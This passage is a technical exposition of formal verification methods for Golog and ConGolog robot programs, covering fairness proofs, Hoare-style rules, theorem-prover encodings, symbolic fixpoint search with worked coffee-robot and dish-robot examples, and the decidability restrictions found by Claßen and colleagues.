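3. Every step that does not select p lowers m. A new request uses up a free place, so f falls by one, and n stays the same because the request joins the end of the queue. An ordinary step of the robot lowers r. If the robot selects somebody else, p moves up one place, which takes 12 off m. At the same time r rises by at most 10 and f by one, so m still falls.

4. Let P be any set that contains all configurations in which p was just selected, and also every configuration that has at least one possible step and whose steps all lead into P. Induction on m shows that every reachable configuration with p waiting is in P. By step 1 some step is possible, and by step 3 each step either selects p or leads to a configuration with a smaller m, which is in P already. So the configuration belongs to the least fixpoint EventuallyServed.

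The proof uses the queue's first-in-first-out order and its limit of 100 places. The order prevents anyone from getting ahead of p, so n never rises. On a stack, which serves the latest request first, each newcomer would push p further back. The limit makes f, and therefore m, finite. The proof also shows that p's turn comes within 1,199 steps, because m is at most 1,199 when p asks.

No general procedure produces the formula for m or the invariant in step 1. Somebody has to think of them, and a small change to the program may require new ones.

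### Rules that follow the structure of the program

Written out in full, even a simple Golog program becomes a very complicated second-order formula. Liu (2002), in *A Hoare-Style Proof System for Robot Programs*, avoids this with rules in the style of Tony Hoare's logic for ordinary programs. Its statements are triples {Q} δ {R}: if Q holds before δ runs and δ finishes, R holds afterwards. For a single action, the triple comes from the successor state axioms. Larger programs have rules such as

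```
{Q} δ1 {S} and {S} δ2 {R}   give   {Q} δ1; δ2 {R}
{Q} δ {R}                   gives  {Q} πx. δ {R}     (x not free in Q, R)
{Q ∧ φ} δ {Q}               gives  {Q} while φ do δ {Q ∧ ¬φ}
```

The condition Q in the last rule is a loop invariant. For the dish robot's unloading loop, Q = True is enough, and the rule then gives "no dish is on the robot" as the condition after the loop. The triple expresses partial correctness, so it does not guarantee that the loop ends. In the variant with the fixed list, the loop may never end because the robot can choose unload(d2) forever.

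In one of Liu's examples, a program keeps moving blocks onto other blocks while at least two are on the table. Using the invariant that some block is on the table, Liu proves in nine lines that exactly one block remains there if the program finishes. The proof for a recursive procedure that takes a tower apart needs 26 lines. The person writing the proof supplies the invariants and the conditions between consecutive steps. Liu also assumes an oracle for facts that hold in all executable situations, such as that no block is above itself.

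The rules prove only true triples. For programs without procedures, Liu also shows that they can prove every true triple, provided that the oracle is available and the language can express the intermediate conditions. Sometimes the language cannot express them. For example, one program builds a tower of even height and leaves at most one block outside it. Predicting whether all the blocks end up in the tower requires stating that the number of blocks is even, which the language of the blocks world cannot express.

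For a robot's main loop, the triple {Q} loop δ {R} holds vacuously because the loop never terminates. The program δ\* is more useful because it may stop after any number of rounds. If {Q} δ {Q} holds, so does {Q} δ\* {Q}, so Q is true every time the robot returns to the top of its loop. This covers some safety requirements but no liveness requirements. Liu's rules also don't cover concurrency, so a modeller must include in the program itself any requests that arrive during a round.

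### ConGolog inside a theorem prover

Proofs on paper can contain mistakes, and a theorem prover rules out those in the reasoning. Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque (2002), in *The Cognitive Agents Specification Language and Verification Environment for Multiagent Systems*, encoded ConGolog in PVS, an interactive prover for higher-order logic. The user chooses the main steps of a proof, such as using induction or applying a lemma, and PVS carries out routine simplifications and checks every step. The specification language, CASL, adds the knowledge and goals of several agents to ConGolog, and the verification environment is called CASLve.

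Much of the work went into representing programs as objects. CASLve treats πx. δ as a function that returns a program for each object x, so the user does not have to formalise substitution. But such a function could return a single action a for x = 1, two copies of a for x = 2, and so on, so the length of a run would have no bound in advance. Shapiro and colleagues therefore admit only functions whose results all have the same structure.

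With this restriction, they proved in PVS that every program without while-loops and without δ\* terminates. The proof defines the length of a program as the largest number of actions and tests in any of its runs, and shows that each step shortens the remaining program. The same argument explains why r falls during a coffee delivery. Termination also matters for a robot that runs forever, because each round of its main loop has to end.

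Their application was a meeting scheduler, in which organizer agents ask the participants' personal agents to accept meetings. The lemma shows that the organizers terminate. The personal agents wait in endless loops, but they only react to organizers and take finitely many actions each time, so the whole system should come to rest once a time limit also stops its clock process. Shapiro and colleagues gave this argument informally and left the formal proof for later. In *Specifying and verifying multiagent systems using the cognitive agents specification language (CASL)*, Shapiro later added a framework for verifying a system from proofs about its parts, and proved some properties of three multi-agent systems. Such an environment can in principle handle any requirement that higher-order logic can express, but the user has to know both the application and the prover well.

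### Properties that persist whatever happens next

Many safety requirements have the form "φ holds now and in all future situations". Proving one normally takes second-order induction over situations, and Kelly and Pearce (2010), in *Property persistence in the situation calculus*, replace this induction with a computation on first-order formulas. Kelly (2008), in *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reasoning in the Situation Calculus*, sets out the method in detail. The user supplies φ and a description α of the actions that may occur. The computation then looks one action further ahead in each round:

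```
P⁰    =  φ
Pⁿ⁺¹  =  Pⁿ ∧ ∀a. (α(a) ⊃ Pⁿ regressed through a)
```

Pⁿ holds in a situation exactly if φ is true there and remains true for the next n actions, whichever they are. If two successive formulas are equivalent, the computation has converged, and the last formula is the exact condition under which φ persists forever.

Suppose the dish robot can load a dish only where that dish is dirty, and let α cover the robot's own possible actions. When will d1 stay off the robot forever? Since load(d1, y) is the only action that puts it there, the first round gives

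```
¬OnRobot(d1) ∧ ¬∃y. DirtyDish(d1, y)
```

The second round changes nothing, because none of the robot's actions makes a dish dirty. Induction on ¬OnRobot(d1) alone would fail, since loading d1 makes it false. The computation produces the stronger formula needed for induction, which a person would otherwise have to guess. If α also includes people's reports, the second round gives False, because somebody can always report d1 and the robot can then load it.

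Kelly shows that the results are always correct, and that the method is complete in several cases but not in general. The restriction α applies to each action separately, regardless of the order in which a program performs them. A property that persists under all possible actions therefore persists under any program, but one that depends on the order of the program's actions needs a further step. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2016) provide this step for situation-determined programs in *Verifying ConGolog Programs on Bounded Situation Calculus Theories*. They build the program into the action theory, so that the only executable situations left are those the program can produce.

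### Finding loop invariants automatically

For Hoare triples, too, software can take over the search for invariants. Li and Liu (2015), in *Automatic Verification of Partial Correctness of Golog Programs*, extend regression from single actions to whole programs. For a loop "while φ do δ" that should end with R true, they need a formula η with two properties:

```
η ∧ φ   ⊃  η regressed through δ     (each round preserves η)
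η ∧ ¬φ  ⊃  R                         (η implies R when the loop ends)
```

Their system starts with R ∨ φ, which has the second property, and adds conditions until the first also holds. It also runs the program on a few small test cases and discards any candidate that is false in one of them. A test run that ends with R false refutes the triple. The system verified 22 programs in nine domains, each in at most 46 seconds, but for half of them R ∨ φ was already an invariant. It could not handle arithmetic.

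Mo, Li and Liu (2016), in *Automatic Verification of Golog Programs via Predicate Abstraction*, search for the additional conditions more systematically. Predicate abstraction builds formulas from a finite set of predicates, here taken from the program and the triple. The system tries short combinations first, with different quantifiers and numerical bounds, and an automatic solver checks them. In one example, the program goes through an array from right to left, and the goal is to visit every cell. In one second, the system found the condition that all cells to the right of the current position have been visited.

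The system verified five of six programs with arithmetic. Three took one or two seconds each, a search through an array took 444 seconds, and a sorting program took 230. It could not verify the sixth, which visits every cell of a grid, because the invariant needs two new conditions at once and the system adds them one at a time. The broader search was much slower on the earlier examples, and the average for one robot domain rose from 3 seconds to 816. Mo and colleagues report success on all the earlier examples, though their published results list only 18 programs. The user has to supply the triple, one or two test cases, and basic facts such as the types of objects.

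The sorting program can run forever even though its triple has been verified. It moves right when a number is smaller than its neighbour, and otherwise swaps the two and starts again from the left. If two equal numbers end up side by side, it swaps them forever. The triple is still true because it concerns only runs that finish.

Mo and colleagues dealt with a similar gap when verifying strategies for games. In one game, two players take turns removing one, two or three stones, and whoever takes the last stone loses. A triple about the end of the game would also hold for a strategy that leaves its player without a move before the game is over. So they also proved a second triple, about a loop that may stop after any round, to show that the strategy always provides a next move. The two proofs took 13 and 3 seconds and cover any initial number of stones from which the strategy can win.

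### What a failed attempt means

None of these methods requires a finite world or a special form of action theory, but this generality means that they can't guarantee an answer. Second-order logic has no complete proof system, so a requirement may follow from the axioms even though it has no derivation in the system being used. Even when a proof exists, there is no limit on how long finding it may take. The system by Mo and colleagues therefore returns yes, no or undetermined.

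A proof attempt can get stuck because the requirement is false, the invariant is too weak, or the solver ran out of time. Inspecting the unproved goal often helps, as with startGo(CM, CM) above. Refuting a requirement means showing that some run violates it. For a safety requirement, a finite run is enough, and testing may find one. To refute "every run eventually reaches ψ", one can prove by coinduction that some endless run avoids ψ. If the initial axioms are incomplete, it may be that neither the requirement nor its negation follows from them. For example, if the axioms do not settle whether a third dish is dirty in r1, a claim that depends on that dish can be neither proved nor refuted until the modeller adds the missing fact.

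### Machine-written proofs

The main objection to this approach has always been the labour it requires. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years. AI systems can now do part of this work by writing machine-checkable proofs.

No such proofs about Golog programs seem to have appeared. The approach should carry over, because the hard part of the fairness proof was finding m and the invariant, and a proof checker can test any candidates for these, whether a person or a machine suggests them. Someone would first have to formalize the semantics of ConGolog in a current proof assistant, as Shapiro and colleagues once did in PVS.

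## Searching all runs symbolically

For the fairness proof of the coffee robot, someone had to think of an invariant for each point of the program. Claßen and Lakemeyer's method computes such conditions automatically. As in model checking, it steps backwards from a set of configurations until the set stops changing, but it represents each set by formulas.

### Drawing the program as a graph

The characteristic graph of a program has one node for each point that a run can reach in the program. A node consists of the remaining program and the condition under which the run may end there. An edge has a label of the form πx: t/φ, which means that one may do action t after choosing objects for the variables x, provided that φ holds. The graph follows the structure of the program:

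| Program | Its graph |
|---|---|
| a | two nodes and an edge a between them; the run may end only at the second node |
| φ? | one node without edges; the run may end there if φ holds |
| δ1; δ2 | both graphs; wherever δ1 may end, add copies of the first edges of δ2, with the condition for ending δ1 |
| δ1 \| δ2 | both graphs, and a new start node with copies of the first edges of each |
| πx. δ | the graph of δ with a new start node, whose edges also choose x |
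| δ* | the graph of δ with a new start node, where the run may always end; edges that can complete δ lead back to this node |
| δ1 ‖ δ2 | one node for each pair of nodes; an edge moves one program and leaves the other where it is |

For the coffee program without movement, the construction goes as follows:

1. The sequence selectRequest(p); pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(p) gives a chain of four nodes and three edges.
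2. The pick operator changes the first edge to πp: selectRequest(p). The later edge bringCoffee(p) still contains p, which now stands for the person chosen earlier.
3. The test in front of the chain has no edge of its own, so its condition moves to the first edge, which becomes πp: selectRequest(p)/¬Empty(queue). In the same way, the else branch becomes the single edge wait/Empty(queue).
4. The choice between the branches gives both edges a common start node, v0.
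5. The loop sends bringCoffee(p) and wait back to v0. Since loop δ abbreviates (True?; δ)\*; False?, the final test makes it impossible for the run to end anywhere.
6. The environment's program is a loop with a single node and the edge πa: a/Exo(a). Running it concurrently adds a copy of this edge to every node.

Three nodes remain. At v0 the robot is at the top of its loop, at v1 it has selected somebody and must pick up a cup, and at v2 it must bring the cup to that person. The last step is to add each action's precondition to its edge:

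| From | Action | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | wait | v0 | Empty(queue) |
| v0 | πp: selectRequest(p) | v1 | ¬Empty(queue) ∧ IsFirst(queue, p) |
| v1 | pickupCoffee | v2 | ¬HoldingCoffee |
| v2 | bringCoffee(p) | v0 | HoldingCoffee |
| each node | any request | the same node | ¬Full(queue) |

The graph is finite because p remains a variable, even though infinitely many people can ask for coffee. Concurrency makes the graph grow quickly. A second coffee robot would bring it to 3 × 3 = 9 nodes, and a third to 27. The verification procedures apply to programs made of one or more endless loops running concurrently, the usual form of a robot program with its environment.

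### A formula for each node

The search gives every node v a formula L(v), called its label. The label stands for all configurations in which the program is at v and the formula is true. For example, the label Empty(queue) at v1 covers every configuration in which the robot must pick up a cup for somebody and nobody else is waiting, regardless of who that person is or how many actions came before.

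The backward step computes, for each node, the condition under which some next action leads to a configuration that the labels cover:

```
PRE(v, L)  =  the disjunction, over all edges  v —πx: t/φ→ v′,
              of  ∃x. (φ ∧ L(v′) regressed through t)
```

Regression uses the successor state axioms, as before, plus an extra rule for Occ. Regressing Occ(t′) through the action t gives the equation t = t′, because t is then the last action.

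Suppose every node has the label Empty(queue), and we want PRE(v0, L). The edge for a request contributes False, since a request always leaves somebody in the queue. The edge for wait contributes Empty(queue), since waiting changes nothing. The edge for selectRequest contributes the condition that exactly one request is in the queue. The disjunction of the three is true when the queue holds at most one request. One of the test questions in *Symbolic Verification of GOLOG Programs with First-Order BDDs* (Claßen, 2018) is whether the queue can be empty after the first action. It can, because the queue is empty at the start and so satisfies this condition.

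### The procedures for "next", "until" and "always"

Each procedure takes a program δ and one or two formulas without temporal operators. It returns a formula about the initial state:

```
CheckEX(δ, φ):            φ holds after the first action of some run
    for every node v:  L(v) := φ
    return PRE(v0, L)

CheckEU(δ, φ, ψ):         on some run, φ holds until ψ does
    for every node v:  L(v) := ψ
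    repeat
        L′ := L
        for every node v:  L(v) := L′(v) ∨ (φ ∧ PRE(v, L′))
    until L(v) ≡ L′(v) for every node v
    return L(v0)

CheckEG(δ, φ):            on some run, φ always holds
    for every node v:  L(v) := φ
    repeat
        L′ := L
        for every node v:  L(v) := L′(v) ∧ PRE(v, L′)
    until L(v) ≡ L′(v) for every node v
    return L(v0)
```

The labels in CheckEU start small and grow towards a least fixpoint, while those in CheckEG start large and shrink towards a greatest fixpoint. This version has one formula per node, as in the later presentation by Claßen and colleagues. The original version allowed a node to have several labels, implicitly joined by "or". In the queue example below, v0 would then have three labels after the first round and up to 24 after the second, before any simplification.

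Requirements on all runs reduce to these procedures by negation:

```
AX φ        =  ¬EX ¬φ
AG φ        =  ¬E(True U ¬φ)
AF φ        =  ¬EG ¬φ
A(φ U ψ)    =  ¬E(¬ψ U (¬φ ∧ ¬ψ))  ∧  ¬EG ¬ψ
```

If a requirement contains several path quantifiers, the method works from the inside out. It replaces the innermost quantified part with the formula the procedure returns, then treats this formula like any other condition on the current state. This fits the semantics of ESG, in which every path quantifier starts its program from the beginning.

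Kelly and Pearce's persistence method is the special case in which the program may do any action at any time. The graph then has a single node, and CheckEU computes the condition under which φ can become false. With more nodes, the search also accounts for the order in which the program does its actions.

### If the computation ends, the answer is right

Let Σ be the whole action theory, Σ0 its initial axioms, and Φ a requirement built from these operators. Suppose the computation for Φ ends and returns the formula C. The soundness theorem by Claßen and Lakemeyer then states, assuming unique names for actions, that

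```
Φ follows from Σ   exactly if   C follows from Σ0.
```

The formula C contains no temporal operators, so the final check is an ordinary first-order proof about the initial state. If the check fails, C is still the exact condition on the initial state under which the requirement holds, so a modeller can see which initial fact is missing.

The theorem holds for "until" because, once a round adds nothing, the labels cover runs of every length. After n rounds, they cover exactly the configurations from which some run reaches ψ within n actions, with φ true until then. If one more round adds nothing, no later round can add anything either.

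For "always", the labels after n rounds cover the configurations from which φ can stay true for the next n actions. This does not guarantee an endless run, because a robot that first picks any number and then does that many actions has runs of every finite length but no endless one. Once the labels stop changing, however, every configuration they cover has a step to another configuration they cover, and following such steps forever produces the endless run.

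### Can the robot go forever without selecting anyone?

In the published example, the queue has two places, and the task is to check whether some run of the coffee robot and its environment never contains a selectRequest action. If N stands for ¬∃p. Occ(selectRequest(p)), "nobody was just selected", this check is CheckEG(δ, N), and all three nodes start with the label N.

In the first round, v0 has three outgoing edges to consider:

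- A request is possible if the queue is not full, and N is true after it. The edge contributes ¬Full(queue).
- Waiting is possible if the queue is empty, and N is true after it. The edge contributes Empty(queue).
- After selectRequest(p), N is false. The edge contributes False.

An empty queue is not full, so the disjunction simplifies to ¬Full(queue), and the new label of v0 is N ∧ ¬Full(queue). If the queue is full, the robot has to select somebody at once. The other two nodes, v1 and v2, have two edges each. At v1 the robot can pick up a cup if its hand is free, or a request can arrive if there is space, so the label becomes N ∧ (¬Full(queue) ∨ ¬HoldingCoffee). Similarly, the label of v2 becomes N ∧ (¬Full(queue) ∨ HoldingCoffee).

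The complete computation takes five rounds. N belongs to every label, so the table leaves it out:

| Round | v0 | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | True | True |
| 1 | not full | not full, or no coffee in hand | not full, or coffee in hand |
| 2 | empty | empty, or no coffee in hand | empty, or one request and coffee in hand |
| 3 | empty | not full, and no coffee in hand | empty, and coffee in hand |
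| 4 | empty | empty, and no coffee in hand | empty, and coffee in hand |
| 5 | empty | empty, and no coffee in hand | empty, and coffee in hand |

Each row shows how long the robot can put off the next selection. For example, suppose the robot is at v1, holding no coffee, with one request in the queue. Three more actions can happen without a selection: a new request arrives, the robot picks up a cup, and it delivers the cup. Then the queue is full and the robot is at v0, so it has to select somebody. The starting configuration is therefore still in the label after round 3 but gone after round 4.

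Round 5 changes nothing, so the computation ends and returns N ∧ Empty(queue). Both conditions hold in S0, where no action has happened yet and the queue is empty. The run in question therefore exists. In this run, nobody ever asks for coffee and the robot waits forever.

The labels never mention any particular person. They use only three formulas about the queue:

```
Q1:  queue = list(e, e)
Q2:  ∃x. x ≠ e ∧ queue = list(x, e)
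Q3:  ∃x, y. x ≠ e ∧ y ≠ e ∧ queue = list(x, y)
```

Regression always stays within this set. For Q3 to hold after a request, Q2 must hold before it, and for Q2 to hold after, Q1 must hold before. No request can make Q1 true. A selection works in the opposite direction, and the other actions do not change the queue.

This also explains why the search has to end here. Combining the three formulas with HoldingCoffee or its negation gives six cases. In CheckEG, each label consists of N and some of these cases, and every round either removes a case from some label or changes nothing. With three nodes, at most 18 cases can be removed. A model checker that lists named people would have to distinguish 111 queue contents for ten people and 10,101 for a hundred.

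Some computations end sooner. Claßen and colleagues asked whether dish x can stay dirty in room y forever when the robot and the environment choose from two dishes and two rooms. The initial label is DirtyDish(x, y), with x and y as free variables. The backward step gives

```
DirtyDish(x, y) ∨ ((x = d1 ∨ x = d2) ∧ (y = r1 ∨ y = r2))
```

because a request can report either dish in either room. CheckEG joins this to the old label with "and", which gives DirtyDish(x, y) again, so the search ends after one round.

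### Two gaps in the published example and theorem

Read strictly, the coffee robot's queue axiom contradicts itself. If the queue is full and Sue asks for coffee, the axiom permits no value for the new queue. But a function always has a value, even after an impossible action, so no world satisfies the axiom and every requirement follows from it. A modeller can repair this by leaving the queue unchanged in such cases. The name e, which marks an empty place, must then be unable to ask for coffee. Claßen included this precondition in 2018. Without it, e could keep making requests without filling the queue, and the robot might never get to act. The computation above remains valid with these repairs, since the edges allow only possible actions.

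The other gap is in the theorem. ESG excludes runs that get stuck, but CheckEX and CheckEU look for a finite path without checking whether the run can continue after it. For example, the faulty coffee program with movement gets stuck after selecting somebody. CheckEU returns yes when used to check whether the robot can ever select anyone, but the answer in ESG is no because no endless run contains a selection.

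For safety requirements, the procedure's answer is usually more useful than ESG's. If a robot drives down the stairs and then cannot move, ESG excludes that run, so "the robot is never on the stairs" may be true in ESG, but CheckEU still finds the path to the stairs. If no reachable configuration is stuck, every finite path belongs to an endless run and the theorem holds as stated.

The same search can establish this. A configuration at node v is stuck if no edge is possible, so one starts with the label ¬PRE(v, True), where True is the label of every node, and then runs the loop of CheckEU with φ = True. For the coffee robot without movement and a queue of two places, this gives:

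| Round | v0 | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | False | full, and coffee in hand | full, and no coffee in hand |
| 1 | False | not empty, and coffee in hand | not empty, and no coffee in hand |
| 2 | full, and coffee in hand | coffee in hand | no coffee in hand |
| 3 | not empty, and coffee in hand | coffee in hand | no coffee in hand |
| 4 | coffee in hand | coffee in hand | no coffee in hand |

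A fifth round changes nothing. The system can get stuck if and only if the robot starts with a cup in its hand, because it can then select a person but never pick up a second cup. The initial axiom ¬HoldingCoffee(S0) rules this out. The initial axioms Claßen printed in 2018 specify only that the queue is empty, so the robot can get stuck in that version.

### Extending the search to arbitrary temporal formulas

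The three procedures cannot directly check the coffee robot's main requirement:

```
A G (Occ(requestCoffee(p)) ⊃ F Occ(selectRequest(p)))
```

The procedures need a path quantifier for each temporal operator, but here the F inside G has none. For this requirement, replacing F with AF does not change the meaning, as long as the inner quantifier continues with the rest of the program. One would first run CheckEG with ¬Occ(selectRequest(p)) and keep the final labels of all three nodes, whereas the original method keeps only the label of v0. In reachable configurations, these labels amount to "p was not just selected and is not in the queue". A search would then find no configuration that satisfies its label and in which p has just asked for coffee, because a request puts p in the queue. Every request therefore leads to a selection.

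The trick does not work for requirements with a fairness assumption, such as A(GF RobotActed ⊃ GF ¬DirtyDish(d1, r1)). In 2010 the same two authors extended their method to arbitrary temporal formulas. They followed the classical algorithm for CTL\* and added techniques for first-order quantification.

The classical algorithm also works from the innermost path quantifier outwards. For the formula under each quantifier, it records the obligations that still have to be met along the run. If F ψ has to hold at some point and ψ is not yet true, the obligation remains until ψ becomes true. The algorithm combines the system's graph with all possible records and looks for an infinite run on which no obligation remains unmet forever.

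This makes the search more expensive in two ways. With n temporal subformulas there can be 2ⁿ different records, and the graph may need a copy of each node for each of them. The search also becomes nested. To find out whether φ can hold infinitely often, one can compute

```
Z := True at every node
repeat
    Z := the configurations from which some run reaches φ
         and then takes one more step into the old Z
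until Z stops changing
```

Each round contains a complete "until" search. In a finite system, these inner searches only add time. With first-order labels, an inner search may never end, and the outer search cannot continue until it does.

Quantifiers create a difficulty that does not arise in the propositional algorithm. In the requirement on coffee requests, p has the same value throughout, so one promise about p is enough. In other formulas, the value of p can change over time. Suppose the robot may also drop requests, and let Waiting(p) be true from p's request until the robot selects p or drops the request. The formula G ∃p. (Waiting(p) ∧ G ¬Occ(bringCoffee(p))) means that at every point somebody is waiting who will never get coffee from then on. Once the robot drops that person's request, somebody else has to take their place in the formula, but the promise that the first person never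 gets coffee remains. The number of such promises can grow without limit, so a record of fixed size is no longer enough and the extension needs special techniques for quantifiers.

Software has made little use of the additional expressive power. The verifier that Claßen described in 2018 accepts only EX, EG and EU, without nesting. Claßen and colleagues note that in 2010 De Giacomo, Lespérance and Pearce applied the same kind of search over these graphs to games between several agents.

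### Where the computation can fail to end

At the end of each round, the procedures test whether the old and new labels are equivalent. Claßen (2013), in *Planning and verification in the agent language Golog*, points out that the method reduces to first-order theorem proving, and equivalence of first-order formulas is undecidable. A complete prover will eventually find a proof if two labels are equivalent, though possibly after a very long time, but it may run forever if they are not.

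An equivalence test that reports only proven equivalences cannot make the answer wrong. If it misses one, the search does another round. Claßen and Lakemeyer found that simple rewriting, such as replacing φ ∧ φ by φ, is often enough. The labels still have to stay small. Regression replaces each fluent by the longer right-hand side of its axiom, so formulas can grow exponentially from round to round. In a first implementation by Claßen, this growth made even the smallest examples fail.

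The labels themselves may also go on changing forever, even if every test succeeds. Take a robot whose program is loop πx. unload(x), with every action always possible. Can it empty its tray? The graph has one node, and CheckEU produces these labels:

```
Round 0:   ¬∃x. OnRobot(x)                       no dish on the robot
Round 1:   ∃y. ∀x. (OnRobot(x) ⊃ x = y)          at most one dish
Round 2:   at most two dishes
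Round n:   at most n dishes
```

No two of these labels are equivalent, so the search never ends. The robot can empty its tray if and only if the tray holds finitely many dishes. First-order logic cannot express "finitely many", so running more rounds or using a better prover would not help.

An unfinished search can still settle some questions. If the initial axioms imply that at most five dishes are on the robot, the label of round 5 follows from them, and one can stop there with the answer yes. However early one stops, a label of CheckEU covers only configurations that satisfy the property being checked, so the search finds any violation of a safety requirement after finitely many rounds. A label of CheckEG covers all configurations that satisfy the property, but may also cover others. If it contradicts the initial axioms after n rounds, no run can keep φ true for n actions. With φ = ¬ψ,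 this proves the liveness requirement that every run reaches ψ, and it bounds the number of actions needed by n. To prove a safety requirement in this way, one has to wait until the labels stop changing.

The tray example does converge if the robot chooses from a fixed list, as in loop (unload(d1) | unload(d2)). After one round the label is "only d1 is on the robot, or only d2, or nothing", and after two it is "nothing other than d1 and d2 is on the robot". The third round leaves the label unchanged, because no available action can remove any other dish.

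## When the search is certain to end, and when no method can be

The backward search can run forever in two ways. A test of whether two labels are equivalent may never finish, or every test may finish while the labels keep changing, as they did for the robot that unloads its tray. Claßen and colleagues found restrictions on the logic, the action effects and the program that together rule out both. They also proved that if any one of these restrictions is dropped, no algorithm can decide every case.

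### A decidable logic is not enough

The equivalence tests are decidable in two-variable logic (FO2), where formulas contain only the variables x and y, and relations have at most two arguments. Validity is decidable because any FO2 sentence that has a model also has a finite one, with a size bound that can be computed in advance.

The restriction is milder than it sounds, since a formula can reuse a variable whose earlier value no longer matters. Two variables are enough to express a path of three edges, or of any other fixed length:

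```
∃x, y. (Edge(x, y) ∧ ∃x. (Edge(y, x) ∧ ∃y. Edge(x, y)))
```

The logic cannot express transitivity, because "if x leads to y and y leads to z, then x leads to z" needs a third variable. Regression through ground actions produces only formulas of the logic if it renames variables where necessary. Regression can take formulas outside some other decidable logics, which are decidable only because they restrict the order of quantifiers, by producing a forbidden order.

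Even so, the search may not end. Take a network in which some objects count as reached, and a single action, step, that adds every object joined by an edge to an object already reached. The edges never change:

```
Reached(x, do(a, s)) ≡
    Reached(x, s) ∨ (a = step ∧ ∃y. (Reached(y, s) ∧ Edge(y, x)))
```

The program is loop step, and the question is whether it ever reaches the object c. CheckEU produces these labels:

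```
Round 0:   Reached(c)
Round 1:   Reached(c) ∨ ∃y. (Edge(y, c) ∧ Reached(y))
Round 2:   ... ∨ ∃y. (Edge(y, c) ∧ ∃x. (Edge(x, y) ∧ Reached(x)))
Round n:   a path of at most n edges leads from a reached object to c
```

All these formulas belong to two-variable logic, so every equivalence test ends, but no test ever finds two consecutive labels equivalent. In a world where the only reached object is exactly n + 1 edges away from c, the label of round n is false and the label of round n + 1 is true. The labels approach the condition "some finite path leads to c", which first-order logic cannot express.

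### The three restrictions

Claßen and colleagues therefore restrict the effects and the program as well:

- **Two-variable logic.** The initial axioms, the tests in the program, the conditions in the axioms and the formulas inside the requirement all belong to it. Every equivalence test then ends, and so does the final check against the initial axioms.
- **Context-free or local effects.** Either all successor state axioms are context-free or all are local-effect. This prevents regression from producing ever new formulas, as it did for step.
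- **Ground actions only.** The program may choose objects only from a fixed list, so πx:{d1, d2}. unload(x) is short for unload(d1) | unload(d2). An unrestricted pick puts a new quantifier in front of the label in every round, which is how the labels for the tray came to count dishes.

An effect is context-free if its condition mentions no fluent, though it may mention relations that never change. An effect is local if the action names every object whose fluent it changes. In a local-effect axiom, γ⁺ and γ⁻ are disjunctions of formulas of the form ∃z. (a = A(y) ∧ φ(y)), where the action's arguments y include all arguments of the fluent, z stands for the action's other arguments, and the context φ contains no quantifiers.

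Four axioms show where the boundaries lie:

```
Broken(x, do(a, s)) ≡
      (a = drop(x) ∧ Fragile(x))
    ∨ (Broken(x, s) ∧ a ≠ repair(x))

Locked(x, do(a, s)) ≡
      ∃y. (a = lock(x, y) ∧ HaveKey(y, s))
    ∨ (Locked(x, s) ∧ ¬∃y. (a = unlock(x, y) ∧ HaveKey(y, s)))

Colour(x, y, do(a, s)) ≡
      (a = paint(x, y) ∧ HavePaint(y, s))
    ∨ (Colour(x, y, s) ∧ ¬∃z. a = paint(x, z))

Dead(x, do(a, s)) ≡
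      ∃y. (a = explode(y) ∧ Close(x, y, s)) ∨ Dead(x, s)
```

The axiom for Broken is both context-free and local, provided that whether an object is fragile never changes. The axiom for Locked is local but not context-free, because HaveKey is a fluent. The axiom for the bomb's effect is not local, because the action explode(y) has the bomb as its only argument and doesn't include the objects affected. It is also not context-free, because Close is a fluent, though it would be if nothing ever moved and Close were a fixed relation.

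Claßen and colleagues count the painting axiom as local, but it does not fit their definition, because painting a chair red makes Colour(chair, y) false for every other colour y, and the action does not name those colours. The mistake is harmless because the convergence argument for local effects also works if one can describe the affected objects without fluents.

Both classes include everything expressible in basic STRIPS, the classical planning language in which each action has a fixed list of facts to add and delete. They exclude some ordinary robot actions. *Verification of Golog Programs over Description Logic Actions* (Zarrieß, 2018) gives the example of dropping a box, which also breaks the fragile things inside it. A later class, the acyclic theories, covers both the box and bomb examples.

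### Why the labels must stop changing

With context-free effects, a ground action always makes the same facts true and the same facts false. If it occurs twice in a sequence, the earlier occurrence does not affect the final state. For example, dropping a vase, repairing it and dropping it again leaves it in the same state as repairing it and dropping it. So only sequences without repetition matter, and a finite set of actions has finitely many of them. The dish robot and its environment have ten ground actions with effects: four requests, four loads and two unloads. These form 9,864,101 sequences without repetition, including the empty one.

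With local effects, the argument is different because the result of an action can depend on the current state. Once the action is ground, its axioms become much simpler. For lock(door1, key2), the condition under which x is locked afterwards is

```
(x = door1 ∧ HaveKey(key2)) ∨ Locked(x)
```

So the action can change only the fact Locked(door1), and whether it does depends only on HaveKey(key2). The program's ground actions together involve only finitely many such facts. The current values of these facts determine their values after any given sequence of actions, and no action changes anything else. m such facts have 2ᵐ combinations of values, so an action sequence can map these combinations to one another in only finitely many ways. Regressing a formula through all possible sequences therefore gives finitely many results, up to equivalence.

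However long the sequence, regression turns the test ∃x. DirtyDish(x, r1) in the dish program into one of five formulas. If, for either d1 or d2, the last event in r1 was a request, the result is True. Otherwise it is one of four formulas, each true if some dish other than those the robot has loaded in r1 is dirty there. The excluded dishes may be d1, d2, both or neither.

The rest of the proof is the same for both classes. Without unrestricted picks, every label combines regressed forms of the requirement and of the program's tests and preconditions, using "and", "or" and "not". There are finitely many such combinations, up to equivalence. Each round can only make a label stronger in CheckEG and only weaker in CheckEU, so a label that has changed never returns to an earlier value, and eventually a round changes no labels.

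Both proofs still work if two-variable logic is replaced with another suitable decidable logic, such as C2, which adds counting. Zarrieß and Claßen also allow quantifiers in the context of a local effect. For example, a door might lock only if some guard is on duty, which is allowed as long as the action names the door.

### The dish robot, and a dish that becomes dirty later

The dish robot with its fixed list meets all three restrictions, and the search for a dish that stays dirty forever did end, after one round, with the label DirtyDish(x, y). That search concerns only dishes that are dirty from the start, so in a clean office the requirement that no dish stays dirty forever would count as proved. To include dishes that become dirty later, one needs a nested formula:

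```
¬∃x, y. ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩ F ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩ G DirtyDish(x, y)
```

The inner search is the one just described and returns DirtyDish(x, y). The outer search, CheckEU, starts from that formula:

```
Round 0:   DirtyDish(x, y)
Round 1:   DirtyDish(x, y) ∨ ((x = d1 ∨ x = d2) ∧ (y = r1 ∨ y = r2))
Round 2:   the same
```

The final label is true for d1 and r1 in every initial state, so the requirement fails even if the office starts clean. Someone can report dish d1 in r1, and the dish can then stay there forever.

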